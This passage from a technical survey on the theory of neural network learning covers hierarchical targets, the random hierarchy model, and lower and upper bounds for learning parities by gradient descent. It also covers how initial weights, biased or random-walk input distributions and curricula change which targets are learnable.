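Dandi and colleagues proved the three-layer result for layerwise training, assuming that all the aᵢ equal 1, g has a linear part, p has a part of degree 2, and the Hermite coefficients of g from degree 2 to k are zero. The second layer takes one large gradient step, corrected for the correlations between its input features. Without this correction, the step would need about d^(2kε) examples, which is 10¹² in the example above and would cancel the advantage at that stage. For targets with more levels, they proved only that a network can learn the next level if the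 layers below have recovered theirs perfectly. The same reduction in dimension also seemed to occur in their simulations, which used ordinary minibatch training, in one case with all three layers trained together.

### Hidden steps and labelled steps

In deep quadratic functions, the target contains the intermediate products as separate terms. The intermediate steps can also be hidden in the process that generates the data, as in the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024. This model generates an input from its label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. It replaces the label with a short string of symbols, then replaces each symbol with another short string, and so on for L levels, until the string has d symbols. Every symbol has r possible replacements, and the model picks one at random each time. The learner sees the label and the final string, but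 none of the strings in between.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a convolutional network with L layers learns this task from r^L samples, up to lower-order factors. If r = 4, L = 10 and strings double in length at each level, then d is 1,024 and r^L is about a million. Cagnetta and colleagues had conjectured from experiments and heuristic arguments that a shallow network needs about r^d samples, which here is about 10⁶¹⁶. No one has proved that shallow networks need that many, so the result does not yet separate deep networks from shallow ones.

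The layer that reads the input is trained first. It learns to predict the label from the first short string alone, so its best output is the probability of each label given that string. Two strings that come from the same hidden symbol give the same probabilities, because the label affects the strings only through that symbol. The layer therefore gives both strings nearly the same output, which serves as a representation of the symbol. The next layer takes these outputs as its input symbols and repeats the process one level up.

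For this to work, different hidden symbols must lead to noticeably different probabilities. The theorem assumes that the difference is at least about r^(−L/2) at the lowest level, which takes about r^L samples to detect. This explains the bound. Ren and colleagues showed that the assumption holds with high probability for randomly drawn replacement rules when r and the number of symbols are of order log d. The theorem also requires that no string comes from two different symbols, and that the network's designer knows how long the replacement strings are.

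They gave three conditions under which layerwise training should work for hierarchical targets in general. The output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the hierarchy, the higher-level parts must not lead the lower layers to learn the wrong features, and the lower layers must learn features that later layers can reuse. Deep quadratic functions satisfy all three, since each pair has its own term and the monomials are orthogonal. A target consisting of the product x₁x₂⋯x₈ by itself fails the first condition, because it is uncorrelated with the product of any pair.

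A teacher can also supply the intermediate steps directly. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, considered tasks with many yes-or-no labels per example, such as "contains a wheel" and "contains a car". Each of the simplest labels is the sign of a constant-degree polynomial in the input, and every other label is the sign of such a polynomial in simpler labels. The learner does not know which labels are simpler, but every training example comes with all of them.

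Under this assumption, layerwise SGD on a residual network learns all the labels in polynomial time, even if the number of levels is polynomial in d. For example, the network can learn the parity of all d bits if each training example has a label for every single bit and for each of the products x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to x₁x₂⋯x_d. Each product is the product of two simpler labels, so the network can learn them in turn. The theorem also covers targets that are probably impossible to learn from their own labels alone, because the intermediate labels can reveal the steps of any polynomial-size circuit.

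The network needs several layers for each level of the hierarchy. When a layer has just learned a label, its output has the right sign but may be far from ±1, so the polynomial for the next label might give the wrong answer. Further layers push the output closer to ±1 before the network moves on to the next level.

Requiring complete labels is a strong restriction, and Daniely notes that in practice an example usually comes with only one of its correct labels. In a simplified model, each extra label can be a majority vote over a random selection of the teacher's intermediate results, so it doesn't have to match any one of them exactly. Every level still needs enough of these labels.

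Every theorem in this section that covers a complete training run assumes that the layers are trained one at a time. This keeps later layers from disturbing what earlier ones have learned, but also from correcting it. If a lower layer fits part of the target that belongs to a higher level, the error stays and can grow from layer to layer. According to Ren and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li gave an example in 2023 in which layerwise training fails. They proved that deep networks can learn such targets if training continues to adjust the lower layers while the higher ones learn, but only for a highly specialised algorithm.

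## When does gradient descent fail on parities, and how much depends on the initial weights?

A deep network can learn a product of 1,024 bits when the target also contains shorter products that lead up to it. Without them, the target is a dense parity. Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy gradient descent cannot learn a random dense parity on any network, but their theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know which bits are in the product. If the product contains all d bits, the learner doesn't have to identify them, and success depends on how the initial weights are distributed.

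### Orthogonal targets and cross-predictability

Suppose the target is a product χ_S of k bits. The gradient of the square loss with respect to a weight w depends on the target only through the average E[χ_S(x) · ∂F/∂w], which is the Fourier coefficient of ∂F/∂w on S. As in the lower bound for correlational queries, the squares of these coefficients over all sets S sum to at most 1 if the average of (∂F/∂w)² is at most 1. For d = 100 and k = 50 there are about 10²⁹ possible sets, so a typical coefficient is at most about 3 · 10⁻¹⁵. The gradient is therefore almost the same for nearly all of these targets, and noise of size 10⁻¹⁰ hides the difference.

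Cross-predictability, which appeared in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), measures this effect for a whole class of targets. Draw two functions f and f′ independently from the class and average their squared correlation:

CP = E_{f,f′}[ (E_x[f(x) f′(x)])² ].

Different parities are uncorrelated, so for random products of k of the d input bits, the cross-predictability (CP) is the chance of drawing the same set twice, 1/C(d, k). In a batch of b examples, different parities can also appear correlated by chance, which raises the value to 1/b + (1 − 1/b) · CP.

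Abbe and Sandon proved that a network trained by noisy gradient descent classifies a new input correctly with probability at most

½ + (J/τ) · (1/b + CP)^(1/4),

where τ is the size of the noise that each step adds to the weights. J is the "junk flow", which comes from a run with coin flips as labels. It adds up the step size times the length of the average gradient over all steps of that run, so it doesn't depend on the target. If J/τ = 1 and CP is negligible, the bound keeps the accuracy below 51% only when b is at least about 10⁸. For small batches it gives no limit, which is consistent with the specially built networks that learn parities from single examples.

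For parities, a sharper version of the argument replaces the exponent ¼ with ½. If d is large enough and the target is a parity chosen at random from all 2^d, gradient descent on the average loss needs at least 2^(d/10) steps to do noticeably better than guessing, even when the noise variance is only 2^(−d/10). For d = 1,000, this bound is about 10³⁰ steps.

Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, argue that gradient descent fails on parities because averaging the gradient over all inputs cancels most of the information that single examples carry. Even exponentially small noise in the averaged gradient then hides the rest. Noise that small in the labels would do no harm, because rounding would remove it.

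SGD on single examples fails too if each step can change only a few weights. Abbe and Sandon proved that a network needs more than polynomially many steps to learn a random parity if it stores each weight in O(log d) bits and updates far fewer than d/log d weights per step. Their own construction, which stores the examples, updates on the order of d weights per step.

The bound depends on the number of possible products of k bits, C(d, k), which equals C(d, d − k). With d = 100, there are about 10²⁹ products of 50 bits, but only 100 products of 99 bits and one of 100 bits. Abbe and Sandon stated that full gradient descent can learn random products of k bits if and only if k is constant, but they did not account for degrees close to d. Their theorem rules out learning when k and d − k both grow with d.

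### Initial alignment

Abbe and Boix-Adserà's symmetry argument gives lower bounds for a single fixed target, but it gives none for the product of all d bits, because reordering the bits leaves that product unchanged.

In 2020 Abbe and Sandon suggested comparing the target with the untrained network instead. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, turned this idea into a definition. The initial alignment of a target f with a network is

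INAL = max_v E_θ[ (E_x[f(x) F_v(x)])² ],

where F_v is the output of neuron v and θ stands for the random initial weights. It is the average squared correlation between the target and the neuron that matches it best.

If a first-layer neuron's weights and bias are Gaussian with variance 1/d, its Fourier coefficient on a product of k bits is roughly proportional to the product of its weights on those bits. Its alignment with the product scales as the square of this coefficient, so it is about d^(−k). For some activation functions, the constant of proportionality is zero at certain values of k. The bias then contributes another factor of about 1/√d to the coefficient, and the alignment falls to about d^(−(k+1)). This happens for ReLU with three bits, where the alignment is about 1.6 · 10⁻⁹ at d = 100.

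Abbe and colleagues proved a lower bound for ±1-valued targets whose alignment with such a neuron shrinks faster than every power of 1/d. They extend the target to d^(1+ε) inputs, for any fixed ε > 0, by adding irrelevant bits. Noisy gradient descent cannot learn this extended target with polynomially many steps and neurons, and the trained network's correlation with it stays below every fixed power of 1/d. The result holds for fully connected networks of any depth and activation function, as long as the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution.

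In the proof, the random signs of the weights make the cross terms cancel, so the alignment becomes a sum over monomials:

INAL(f) = Σ_S f̂(S)² · INAL(χ_S).

For ReLU and many other activation functions, the alignment of a constant-degree monomial shrinks only polynomially, so if the sum is negligible, the target has almost no weight on such monomials. When two copies of the extended target have their inputs in different random orders, a monomial of k bits in one copy can match a monomial in the other only if all k bits land among the other copy's d relevant positions, which happens with probability about d^(−εk). The cross-predictability of all reordered copies is therefore negligible, and Abbe and Sandon's theorem applies.

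The proof needs the added bits. Reordering ten bits doesn't change their product, so the cross-predictability is 1. Adding ten irrelevant bits gives 184,756 distinct reordered copies and lowers the cross-predictability to 1/184,756. The theorem therefore covers the product of half the bits, not all of them. The paper conjectures that the product of all bits is also hard when its alignment is negligible. A network with a cosine activation and ±1 initial weights was also known to learn the product of all d bits but fail after the number of inputs doubles.

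Polynomial activations are an exception to the theorem. An activation of degree k has zero alignment with every product of k + 1 bits, yet gradient descent can learn such products if k is constant. The theorem's bound is also weak. If the extension squares the number of inputs, an alignment of d^(−17) bounds the final correlation only by d^(−2) times a factor that grows with the step size, the number of steps and the network size.

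Unlike cross-predictability, the alignment is easy to estimate from labelled examples without knowing the target's formula. In 2022 Abbe and colleagues estimated it for a two-layer ReLU network with d = 100 and three targets: the majority of all 100 bits, the sign of a nine-term staircase, and a product of three bits. The last two had about a twentieth of majority's alignment, and SGD did not reach good accuracy on either. Both depend on a fixed number of bits, so neither is hard in the sense of the theorem, and their low alignment indicated only that they take longer to learn. When a convolutional network was trained on pairs of image classes, such as frogs and trucks, large differences in alignment also went with large differences in accuracy.

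### Noise stability

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, gave a lower bound that uses a property of the target alone. Let y be a copy of x in which each bit flips independently with probability δ. The noise stability of f is

Stab_δ[f] = E[f(x) f(y)] = Σ_S (1 − 2δ)^|S| f̂(S)².

At δ = ¼, a product of k bits has noise stability 2^(−k), while the majority of many bits has about ⅓.

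Their theorem covers ±1-valued targets that take both values equally often, again extended, this time by d irrelevant bits. With large batches, noisy gradient descent has a loss (half the average squared error) of at least ½ − C·Stab_δ[f]^(1/4), where C grows with the step size, the number of steps and the network size. Always predicting zero gives a loss of ½.

The cross-predictability of the reordered targets is at most the noise stability Stab_¼[f]. When a random reordering places the bits among 2d positions, the chance that k given bits all land in the d relevant positions is at most 2^(−k), which equals the factor (1 − 2δ)^k in the noise stability at δ = ¼.

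The result applies to pointer value retrieval, a test task in which the first few bits give the address of a window of w later bits, and the label is some function of that window. If this function is parity, every monomial of the target contains at least w bits, so the noise stability at δ = ¼ is at most 2^(−w). The bound is considerably weaker because it uses the fourth root of the noise stability. The fourth root of 2^(−w) is 0.18 for a window of ten bits and falls to 0.001 only at 40 bits.

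### Learning the full parity in one step

These results don't establish whether a network can learn the full parity, the product of all d input bits. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that this depends on the initial weights. A two-layer network learns the full parity in one step of gradient descent if its first-layer weights start as random ±1 values, but does no better than guessing if they start as Gaussian values.

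In the first result, the first-layer weights stay fixed, and the second-layer weights start at zero. Training uses the correlation loss, −f(x)F(x), which falls when the output has the same sign as the label. The method works because flipping one input bit changes a neuron's sum ⟨w, x⟩ by exactly 2. The sum therefore determines on how many bits w and x disagree, and

x₁x₂⋯x_d = w₁w₂⋯w_d · (−1)^((d − ⟨w, x⟩)/2).

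For example, if d = 4 and all four weights are +1, a sum of 2 means that exactly one input bit is −1, so the parity is −1.

Each neuron's output therefore depends only on the number that determines the parity. Its correlation with the parity is pⱼΔ, where pⱼ is the product of the neuron's own weights and Δ is the same for all neurons. For ReLU with d = 4 and no bias, the sum equals 4 on one of the 16 inputs and 2 on four of them, and the neuron outputs 0 on the rest, so Δ = (4 − 2 · 4)/16 = −¼. With a suitable bias, |Δ| shrinks only like 1/√d and is about 0.04 for d = 100.

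One gradient step sets each second-layer weight to ηpⱼΔ, and the output becomes

F(x) = ηΔ · Σⱼ pⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + b).

Since w and x play the same role in the formula for the parity, the average of each term pⱼσ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + b) over random weights is Δ times the parity of x. The output therefore averages ηNΔ² times the target. It varies around this average because the weights are random, and the size of the variation depends on M, the largest output a neuron can have. With about d · M²/Δ² neurons, the sign of the output is almost certainly correct on all 2^d inputs at once.

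For ReLU, M is d + 1, so on the order of d⁴ neurons are enough. For a clipped ReLU that stops increasing at 5, M is constant, so on the order of d² neurons are enough. For d = 100, these are 10⁸ and 10⁴ neurons, ignoring constants. If training uses single examples instead of the average gradient, the guaranteed number of steps is about d⁷ for ReLU and d³ for the clipped ReLU.

There is no feature learning here, because the first layer never moves. The lower bound for linear methods doesn't rule this out, since there is only one monomial of degree d. Products that leave out a constant number c of bits are also learnable. The missing bits add noise to each neuron's sum, and the width sufficient for the guarantee rises to d^(4+2⌈c/2⌉), or d⁶ for one or two missing bits.

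Abbe and colleagues also trained both layers on one example at a time with the hinge loss, which is zero once the output agrees with the label by a set margin. They proved that with on the order of d⁴ neurons, at most about d³ steps change the weights, for any input distribution.

### Why Gaussian weights fail

Gaussian weights differ from one another, so each bit changes the sum ⟨w, x⟩ by a different amount, and the sum no longer gives the number of −1s. To measure the loss, take a neuron that outputs 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ > 0 and 0 otherwise. The square of its correlation with the parity is an average over two independent inputs x and x′. The product of their parities is (−1)^m, where m is the number of bits on which they differ. Averaged over the random weights, the square is

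2^(−d) · Σ_m (−1)^m C(d, m) g(m),

where g(m) is the probability that the neuron outputs 1 on both inputs. For d = 3, g takes these values:

| Bits on which the inputs differ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g with ±1 weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| g with Gaussian weights | 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0 |

The average squared correlation is 0.0625 with ±1 weights and 0.022 with Gaussian weights. For d = 9 it is 0.019 and 0.00015.

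The gap widens because the alternating sum is zero whenever g is a polynomial in m of degree less than d. With Gaussian weights, g(m) = ½ − arccos(1 − 2m/d)/2π. This function is smooth, and a polynomial of degree less than d approximates it with exponentially small error, except at values of m near 0 or d, which are exponentially rare. The correlation is therefore exponentially small in d. With ±1 weights, g falls in steps that depend on whether m is odd or even, and the alternating sum measures exactly this dependence.

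This calculation concerns the start of training. To cover a whole run, Abbe and colleagues defined the gradient alignment

GAL_f = E_θ ‖Γ_f(θ) − Γ_r(θ)‖²,

where Γ_f is the average gradient for the target f, and Γ_r is the average gradient when the labels are coin flips. For the correlation loss, Γ_r is zero, so a run on coin-flip labels only adds Gaussian noise to the weights, and its predictions are right half the time. At each step, the real run differs from this one by a gradient of average length at most √GAL_f, which the noise almost hides if it is much larger. After T steps the accuracy is at most

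½ + T√ε/(2τ),

where ε is an upper bound on the gradient alignment for all weight distributions that the coin-flip run passes through. With ε = 10⁻²⁴, τ = 0.001 and a million steps, the accuracy is at most 50.05%.

For ReLU networks with Gaussian initial weights, a bound at initialization is enough. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights keeps them Gaussian with a larger variance, and the gradients grow only by a corresponding factor. Abbe and colleagues concluded that a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian initial weights stays exponentially close to chance on every parity of at least d/2 bits, unless the number of neurons, the number of steps or the step size is exponentially large, or the noise is exponentially small.

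An SQ algorithm can output the full parity without making a query, since the class contains only one function, but this standard network cannot learn it. The proof requires the correlation loss. For the hinge loss, the evidence is a computation of a single neuron's gradient alignment for up to 40 bits. The alignment fell much faster with Gaussian weights than with ±1 weights as the number of bits grew, and a few training steps on random labels did not raise it.

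### Any fixed parity above a minimal size

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that training also fails on smaller products. It too covers two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian initial weights, trained by noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss. For any fixed product of k bits, with k above a minimal size, the average loss after T steps is within e^(−k/18) of zero with high probability, while a perfect network has loss −1. The minimal size grows only with the logarithms of d, N and T, so if k grows faster than log d, the number of steps needed is more than polynomial in d.

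The theorem's constants are large. With d = N = 10,000, a million steps, and initial weights and noise of size 0.01, it applies only to products of about 1,800 bits or more.

The network could represent the target, since k + 1 neurons with moderate weights compute any product of k bits exactly. The obstacle is that the gradients are small. Shoshani and Shamir proved that if w is Gaussian, the average squared Fourier coefficient of the function "1 if ⟨w, x⟩ > 0, else 0" on any k bits is below 6e^(−k/4). If the weights are equal, the function is a majority vote, and the coefficient itself can be as large as about 1/√k.

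The gradient is therefore large at some weights, such as equal weights on the k relevant bits and zero elsewhere. To show that training doesn't drift towards them, the proof compares the run with a random walk whose weights have no preferred direction. This comparison is why the proof uses the correlation loss. For the square loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a single ReLU neuron. Some setting of that neuron improves on always predicting zero by an amount polynomial in 1/k, but gradient descent needs exponentially many steps in k to gain more than an exponentially small amount.

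### Between ±1 and Gaussian weights

Abbe and colleagues also studied weights that are ±1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. They proved that a network trained with the hinge loss still learns the full parity if s is at most a small constant divided by d. The noise changes each neuron's sum by about s√d, which has to stay below the parity signal per neuron, about 1/√d. With the correlation loss, learning fails if s is larger than some fixed constant. The range between these two thresholds is open, and their numerical estimates suggest that any constant s, however small, may prevent learning for large d.

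Their 2024 experiments used a ReLU network with three hidden layers, with all layers trained at once using the hinge loss. For d = 50, the test accuracy fell as s increased. The network still learned something at s = 0.1 and s = 0.2, but not with more input bits.

Training also failed with initial weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, and with half, a third or a fifth of the ±1 weights set to zero. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's earlier theorem for weights of 0 and ±1 does not contradict this, because it uses a special activation function and guarantees only a small improvement over always predicting zero.

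## Can a different input distribution make a hard target easy?

Most of the hardness results so far assume uniform inputs, where a guess that contains k − 1 of a parity's k bits looks no better than a guess that contains none. If the bits are biased, the guess with k − 1 of the bits does look better.

### Biased bits

Suppose the bits are still independent, but each has mean μ instead of 0. With μ = ½, for example, a bit is +1 three times out of four. Write each bit as its mean plus a deviation, xᵢ = μ + yᵢ, and multiply out:

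x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) + μ(y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃) + y₁y₂y₃.

The deviations are independent and average to zero, so these terms are uncorrelated and replace the monomials of the Fourier-Walsh expansion. On uniform inputs only the last term remains, so the leap is 3. On biased inputs each relevant bit has its own term with coefficient μ², so the leap is 1. The covariance of the target with a relevant bit is μ²(1 − μ²), or about 0.19 at μ = ½, while its covariance with an irrelevant bit is zero.

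Guesses that contain only some of the right bits also become correlated with the target. At μ = ½, the covariance between the target, a product of three bits, and a guess of the same form is 0 if they share no bits, 0.05 if they share one, 0.23 if they share two and 0.98 if they share all three.

If the bits are independent with mean μ, the covariance between a product of k bits and any one of them is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²). For k = 20, this is about 10⁻⁶ at μ = ½ but 0.026 at μ = 0.9, so long products need a strong bias. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of biased inputs, mixing uniform inputs with some of mean ½. Gradient descent on a specially built model learned short parities exactly, while the advantage of kernel methods over always predicting zero could be made arbitrarily small.

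### Random shifts

Even when all bits have the same bias, a relevant bit can be uncorrelated with the target. For "if x₁ then x₂ else x₃", the covariance of the target with x₁ is ½(μ₃ − μ₂)(1 − μ₁²), where μᵢ is the mean of xᵢ, so it is zero when the means are equal. Every fixed choice of means has hard targets, such as (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)(x₃ − μ₃), which is uncorrelated with every individual bit. Ordinary parity is the special case in which all means are zero.

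Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, therefore drew each mean at random between −η and η, for some η up to ¾. The covariance of a target f with bit j is then

(1 − μⱼ²) · Σ f̂(S) · (product of μᵢ over the other bits i in S),

where the sum runs over the monomials S that contain j. This is a polynomial in the means, and a polynomial of bounded degree is rarely close to zero at a random point. With high probability, every relevant bit therefore has a covariance whose size does not depend on d.

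Their theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks and any target with a fixed number k of relevant bits. If η is constant, about d² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the target's leap. Training has two phases:

1. All first-layer weights start at zero, and all biases and second-layer weights start at one positive value. The first layer takes a single gradient step on the covariance loss, −(f(x) − E[f])(F(x) − E[F]).
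2. The algorithm draws new random biases and trains only the second layer, with any standard convex loss.

Before the first step, every neuron has slope 1 on every input. The step therefore sets each weight to a multiple of the covariance between the target and its input bit, plus sampling noise. About d weights are irrelevant, and their combined effect on a neuron stays small if each is below about 1/d. Reducing the sampling noise to that level takes a batch of about d² examples.

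After this step, all neurons have nearly the same weights, so the second layer's inputs depend on only one weighted sum of the relevant bits. A random shift makes one sum sufficient. For x₁x₂x₃ with means 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the three covariances are −0.09, −0.126 and 0.182, so the sum takes eight different values on the eight patterns of the relevant bits. The ReLU neurons have random biases, so they bend at different points along this sum. If a bend separates each value from the next, the second layer can produce any function of the eight patterns. With equal means, the three weights would be equal and the sum would take only four values, which is enough for a parity but not for a target that is not symmetric in its bits.

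The number of samples needed grows like a power of 1/η, with an exponent that increases with k. With η = 0.1 and six relevant bits, the guaranteed covariance is only of order 10⁻⁵. As η goes to zero, the number of samples needed returns to the d^(k−1) required for uniform inputs.

Cornacchia and colleagues also trained both layers of a network jointly with the square loss on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆. On uniform inputs with d = 50, the loss stalled on plateaus, as expected for a leap of 3. As η rose from 0 to 0.5, the plateaus gradually disappeared and the training time grew more slowly with d.

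Changing the input distribution can also make a hard target easier when the inputs are Gaussian. Shifting the input of He₃ by a nonzero μ gives it a linear term with coefficient 3μ², so its information exponent falls from 3 to 1. When the target is a known function of one unknown direction, a two-stage version of SGD that starts with shifted inputs needs only about d log² d samples.

### Showing the biased examples first

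A network trained on biased inputs may not work on uniform ones. With d = 100 and μ = 0.9, a training input contains about five −1s, while a uniform input contains about 50. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that a network trained only on strongly biased inputs fitted them perfectly but still made errors on uniform ones, even though it had identified the relevant bits.

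Their remedy is a curriculum, a deliberate order of training examples. The network trains first on biased inputs, to find the relevant bits, and then on uniform inputs, to fit the function. They proved that a two-layer network trained this way, one layer at a time and with a covariance loss, learns any product of an even number k of bits in about d³k⁸ time, even if k grows with d. Noisy gradient descent on uniform inputs alone needs time d^Ω(k).

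In an experiment with 20 relevant bits out of 100, a network with 100 hidden neurons was first trained on inputs with μ = 0.95. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at ½ throughout this phase, then fell quickly to zero once uniform training began. Without a curriculum, the network learned nothing in 25,000 epochs.

Some targets equal one parity on inputs with few +1s and a different parity on the rest. For any fixed number of curriculum stages, there is such a target that noisy gradient descent can't learn efficiently, because the earlier stages may reveal only the first parity. Cornacchia and Mossel conjectured that changing the bias continuously would help.

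In their comparison, the curriculum also includes examples that ordinary training never uses. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed this difference by using the same data set for both methods. A fraction ρ of its inputs comes from a biased distribution with mean μ, and the rest are uniform. Standard training mixes the two kinds of input at random. The curriculum trains the first layer on the biased inputs alone, then the second layer on all the inputs.

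Counting the −1s in each input is enough to find the biased inputs, without knowing the target. With d = 100 and μ = 0.98, a biased input has about one −1 and a uniform input has about 50, and the rule selects inputs with fewer than 25.5.

For products of a fixed number of bits, the curriculum needs about d steps, however small ρ is. Without the curriculum, the biased inputs' contribution to the gradient is too small to detect when ρ is very small. If ρ is about d^(−3.5) and the product has at least seven bits, noisy SGD with random batches needs at least about d^1.5 steps. This bound holds for fully connected networks of any depth with about d weights.

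The curriculum takes fewer steps, but it has not been proven to need less data. At d = 100 and ρ = d^(−3.5), only one input in ten million is biased, and the curriculum has to go through about d/ρ inputs for each example in its batch. The lower bound requires added noise and batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, so it does not cover ordinary small-batch SGD.

The experiments cover more realistic conditions. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers, all at once and with the square loss, on a product of five bits with d = 100 and μ = 0.98. They varied ρ from 0.0001 to 0.5. The curriculum reduced the number of samples most at ρ = 0.01. With fresh batches, the number of steps did not depend on ρ under the curriculum but grew as ρ shrank under standard training. At ρ = 0.5 the curriculum did harm. On targets with two monomials, the results were mixed:

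| Target | Effect of the curriculum |
|---|---|
| x₁⋯x₅ + ½x₁⋯x₆ | Clear saving |
| x₁⋯x₅ + ½x₆⋯x₁₁ | Saving on the first term only |
| ½(x₁x₂ + x₁⋯x₆) | Hardly any saving |

The curriculum seems to help mainly with the lowest-degree monomial. A related method, the degree curriculum, uses more stages and raises the permitted number of −1s step by step.

### Inputs that follow a random walk

Examples that arrive in sequence often resemble the ones before them, as video frames do. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel studied a simple version in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026). The first input is uniform, and each later input is a copy of the previous one, except that one randomly chosen bit flips with probability p. Each input is still uniformly distributed on its own, so only the order of the inputs carries extra information.

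If the label changes between two consecutive examples, the bit that flipped is relevant. For a parity, flipping a relevant bit always changes the label. With d = 50, p = ½ and five relevant bits, it takes about 230 steps on average for all five to flip at least once.

The theorem shows that a network can use this information without an explicit search. The first layer takes one step on a temporal-difference loss, which compares the change in the label, Δf, with the change in the network's output. All first-layer weights start at zero, so the gradient on weight j is proportional to the average of Δf · Δxⱼ over the batch. For an irrelevant bit, this product is always zero because xⱼ and the label never change together. For a relevant bit of a parity, the product is +4 or −4 with equal probability whenever xⱼ flips.

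The average for a relevant bit is therefore also close to zero, but random fluctuations make it nonzero. A large step size turns these fluctuations into weights of constant size on the relevant bits. Because these weights are random, the weighted sum of the relevant bits usually takes a different value for each pattern of those bits, as it does with random shifts. Training the second layer with the ordinary square loss then fits the target.

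For a fixed number of relevant bits, the whole procedure takes about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and reaches small error on uniform inputs. It requires each relevant bit to have non-negligible influence, defined as the sum of the squared coefficients of the monomials that contain it.

With a standard loss and very large batches, the advantage disappears. A long stretch of the walk visits inputs almost uniformly, so the average gradient is close to the one from independent examples. Cornacchia and colleagues proved a lower bound for this case, but for parities it rules out learning in about d steps only if the parity involves at least seven bits and the batch contains more than about d⁷ examples.

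Results differ with small batches. In experiments with d = 50, a product of five bits as the target and one example per step, a deeper network trained on the random walk learned with both the temporal-difference loss and the plain square loss, sometimes faster with the square loss. On independent inputs it learned nothing significant. No theorem yet explains why the square loss succeeds.

### Inputs made of noisy copies

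The features of a real input are also correlated with each other. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) assumes that the label depends on a fixed number N of hidden bits and that the network sees d features in N groups. Each feature is a noisy copy of its group's hidden bit. For example, 300 features might contain 100 copies of each of three hidden bits, where each copy is flipped with probability 0.2.

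The copies remove the long plateau at the start of training. A neuron's effective starting weight on a hidden bit is the sum of its weights on all the copies, scaled by their reliability. In the example, this weight is about 0.35 in size, compared with 0.06 for a single feature, and it does not shrink as d grows.

Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that layerwise SGD on a two-layer network learns any function of the hidden bits from a number of samples that grows only like a power of log d. The theorem requires every group to carry a constant share of the total signal, and that total to grow in proportion to d. It also requires a polynomial activation of degree at least 2^N, and the network's width grows like 2^N. A second theorem allows much noisier copies if the groups have equal size and the target meets a further condition.

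In simulations with a parity of three hidden bits and ordinary joint training, the number of samples needed stayed roughly constant for large d. In another experiment, networks were trained to tell three cell types apart from gene-expression measurements of about 12,000 cells. For a given amount of data, accuracy was nearly the same with any number of genes from 200 up. But the three types are already well separated in these data, so the experiment does not test whether copies make a difficult target easy.

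### The power to choose inputs

A learner that can choose its inputs can learn parities without a neural network. It can query the label of one input, flip a bit and query again. These are called membership queries. The lower bounds for uniform inputs do not apply to a learner that can make them, so the results on other distributions do not contradict those bounds.

The objection is strongest when the input distribution depends on the target. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020), half of the inputs are uniformly random, and in the other half the relevant bits are all equal. The number k of relevant bits is odd, so in the second half the label equals each of them. Gradient descent finds the relevant bits in its first step, while linear methods need the number of features or the size of the weights to be exponential in k. But only someone who already knows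 the relevant bits can produce such inputs, and a learner could find these bits without labels by checking which bits tend to agree.

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, showed that if the training distribution may depend on the target, it can encode a description of the target, which a specially built network can decode while ignoring the labels. They regard this as a form of cheating, so they also study distributions that must be chosen before the target is known.

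A single input distribution can make every parity easy to learn. Half of the inputs are uniform, and in the other half each bit is −1 with probability 1/d. A simple algorithm then learns any parity from about d² examples, even with noisy labels, and the result holds for every test distribution. No comparably efficient method is known for noisy parities on uniform inputs alone. However, the biased half is almost equivalent to querying the bits one at a time, because about 37% of its inputs contain exactly one −1, and without noise the label of such an input is −1 exactly when that bit is in the parity.

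Medvedev and colleagues argue that choosing the input distribution is realistic, because much of the progress in current machine learning comes from choosing better training data. They also argue that the overall mixture of examples matters more than their order. That fits the curriculum experiments, in which ordering the data helped when biased inputs were rare but not when they made up half of it.

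The other results require less control over the inputs. Abbe and colleagues' curriculum only reorders existing data, though the data must contain some biased inputs. In the random-walk model, the learner chooses none of the inputs. Even so, according to Cornacchia and colleagues, Elbaz and coauthors proved in 2005 that learning from random walks is strictly more powerful than learning from independent uniform examples, under cryptographic assumptions.

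Random shifts are the least open to the objection, since nobody has to design them and most of them work whatever the target. They suggest that the hardness of sparse parities depends on an exact balance that real data rarely have. But the theorem assumes independent bits, and the resources needed for learning rise steeply with the number of relevant bits.

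## What does a trained network do on inputs missing from its training set?

Under the biased distributions of the previous section, every string of bits could appear in training, though some were rare. Suppose instead that some strings never appear. Many functions then fit every training example but differ on the missing strings, and a large network can represent all of them. Which one the network learns depends on the architecture and the training algorithm, and more data from the same distribution does not change that.

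### A bit that never changes

Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and x₁ equals +1 in every training input. Then x₁x₂, x₂ and every mixture (1 − c)·x₂ + c·x₁x₂ agree on the training set. On inputs where x₁ = −1, however, x₂ always has the wrong sign, and the mixture with c = ½ outputs 0.

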